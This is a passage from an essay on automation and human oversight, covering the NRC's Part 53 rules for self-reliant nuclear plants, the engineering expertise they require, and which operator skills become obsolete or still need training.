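The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wanted a time limit, such as 72 hours or seven days, after which a self-reliant plant could count on human help. The NRC refused because an arbitrary limit wouldn't show that the plant reaches a defined end state without human action. The refusal was sensible, since a plant that needs help on the fourth day still needs people who can provide it, even if they have much longer to prepare.

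Another commenter asked the NRC to name software alongside inherent physical characteristics as a way to meet the fourth criterion. The NRC declined, saying it wanted highly robust protections against human error. It does let applicants choose how to meet the criteria overall, including through automation. The NRC considers whether safety relies on the operator, rather than how autonomous the plant is, so a highly automated plant that still depends on its operator for safety remains subject to the stricter rules.

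Other critics thought the draft too lenient. A commenter from New York State wanted the new operators to have licences and medical checks similar to those for other reactor operators. The NRC disagreed because it expects the new operators to have no role in fulfilling safety functions. But it accepted a suggestion that operators at both classes of plant should be able to shut the reactor down immediately. It also reworded the fifth criterion to avoid discouraging operators from providing extra protection.

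In its analysis of the draft rule, the NRC estimated that a plant using these operators would save about $2 million. That is small compared with the cost of designing a reactor, so a company would probably need other reasons to choose a self-reliant design. The rule is also too new to provide evidence about accidents.

### What the machine still leaves to people

Engineers can only analyse accidents they have thought of. Part 53 therefore requires every plant to give its operators access to engineering expertise for situations that their procedures and training don't cover. The engineer may be off site, but must know the plant and have a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. The industry group objected to requiring a degree, but the NRC kept the requirement, reasoning that a novel incident calls for a grasp of scientific fundamentals.

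An overseer who is out of practice is unlikely to handle an unforeseen emergency well if she has only seconds to act. This is less certain if the automatic fallback has already stabilised the plant and she has several hours and an engineer on the phone. Unforeseen emergencies are therefore a good reason to keep people who understand the system, but not to depend on them for a fast rescue.

Somebody also has to authorise the next steps, such as restarting the plant or departing from its licence, and may have to answer for that decision. But if the design rules out human takeover, she can't fairly be blamed for failing to take over. The people who certified that the plant didn't need her to take over must answer for that claim.

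Employers may be tempted to say that they don't rely on takeover while still expecting overseers to step in when the system fails. Other industries could guard against this by borrowing the idea behind Part 53 and listing every human action that their safety cases depend on. For each action, the employer should either provide practice and a test or change the design so that the action is no longer needed; otherwise, it has a capability gap.

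### Which skills become obsolete

Better tools often make old skills obsolete, and paying to preserve those skills is then sentimental. A skill is safe to drop when no plausible failure would leave it as the only protection. For example, Casner's pilots had largely lost the ability to navigate by radio beacons. This matters little if a separate system or an air traffic controller can guide them when the flight computer fails, but a great deal if the beacons are all they have. An employer can test whether a skill is still needed by simulating failures while nobody touches the controls. If the system stays safe every time, people probably no longer need the skill for those failures.

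If the chemical plant passed such a test and ruled out takeover, its overseer would still have all four of her tasks, but they would change.

| Task | What she no longer needs to do | What she still needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Catch the first sign of every fault | Notice that the automatic fallback hasn't worked |
| Diagnosing | Find the cause within minutes | Work out with an engineer what happened before anyone restarts the plant |
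| Authorising | | Judge whether a restart or an exception to the rules is justified |
| Taking over or stopping | Steer the process by hand | Start a shutdown, and know when to |

Most of the skills she still needs are cognitive, and cognitive skills faded faster in Arthur's analysis. She needs less practice than before, particularly at acting quickly, but she still needs some. Her employer can drop the hours of running the plant by hand and keep the sessions on diagnosis.

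The plant should be more careful about dropping manual work from the training of new operators, because people may learn one skill by practising another, as Sumner did by writing Bun by hand before he supervised its translation. It could first teach some trainees with manual work and some without, then compare how well they do the tasks that remain.
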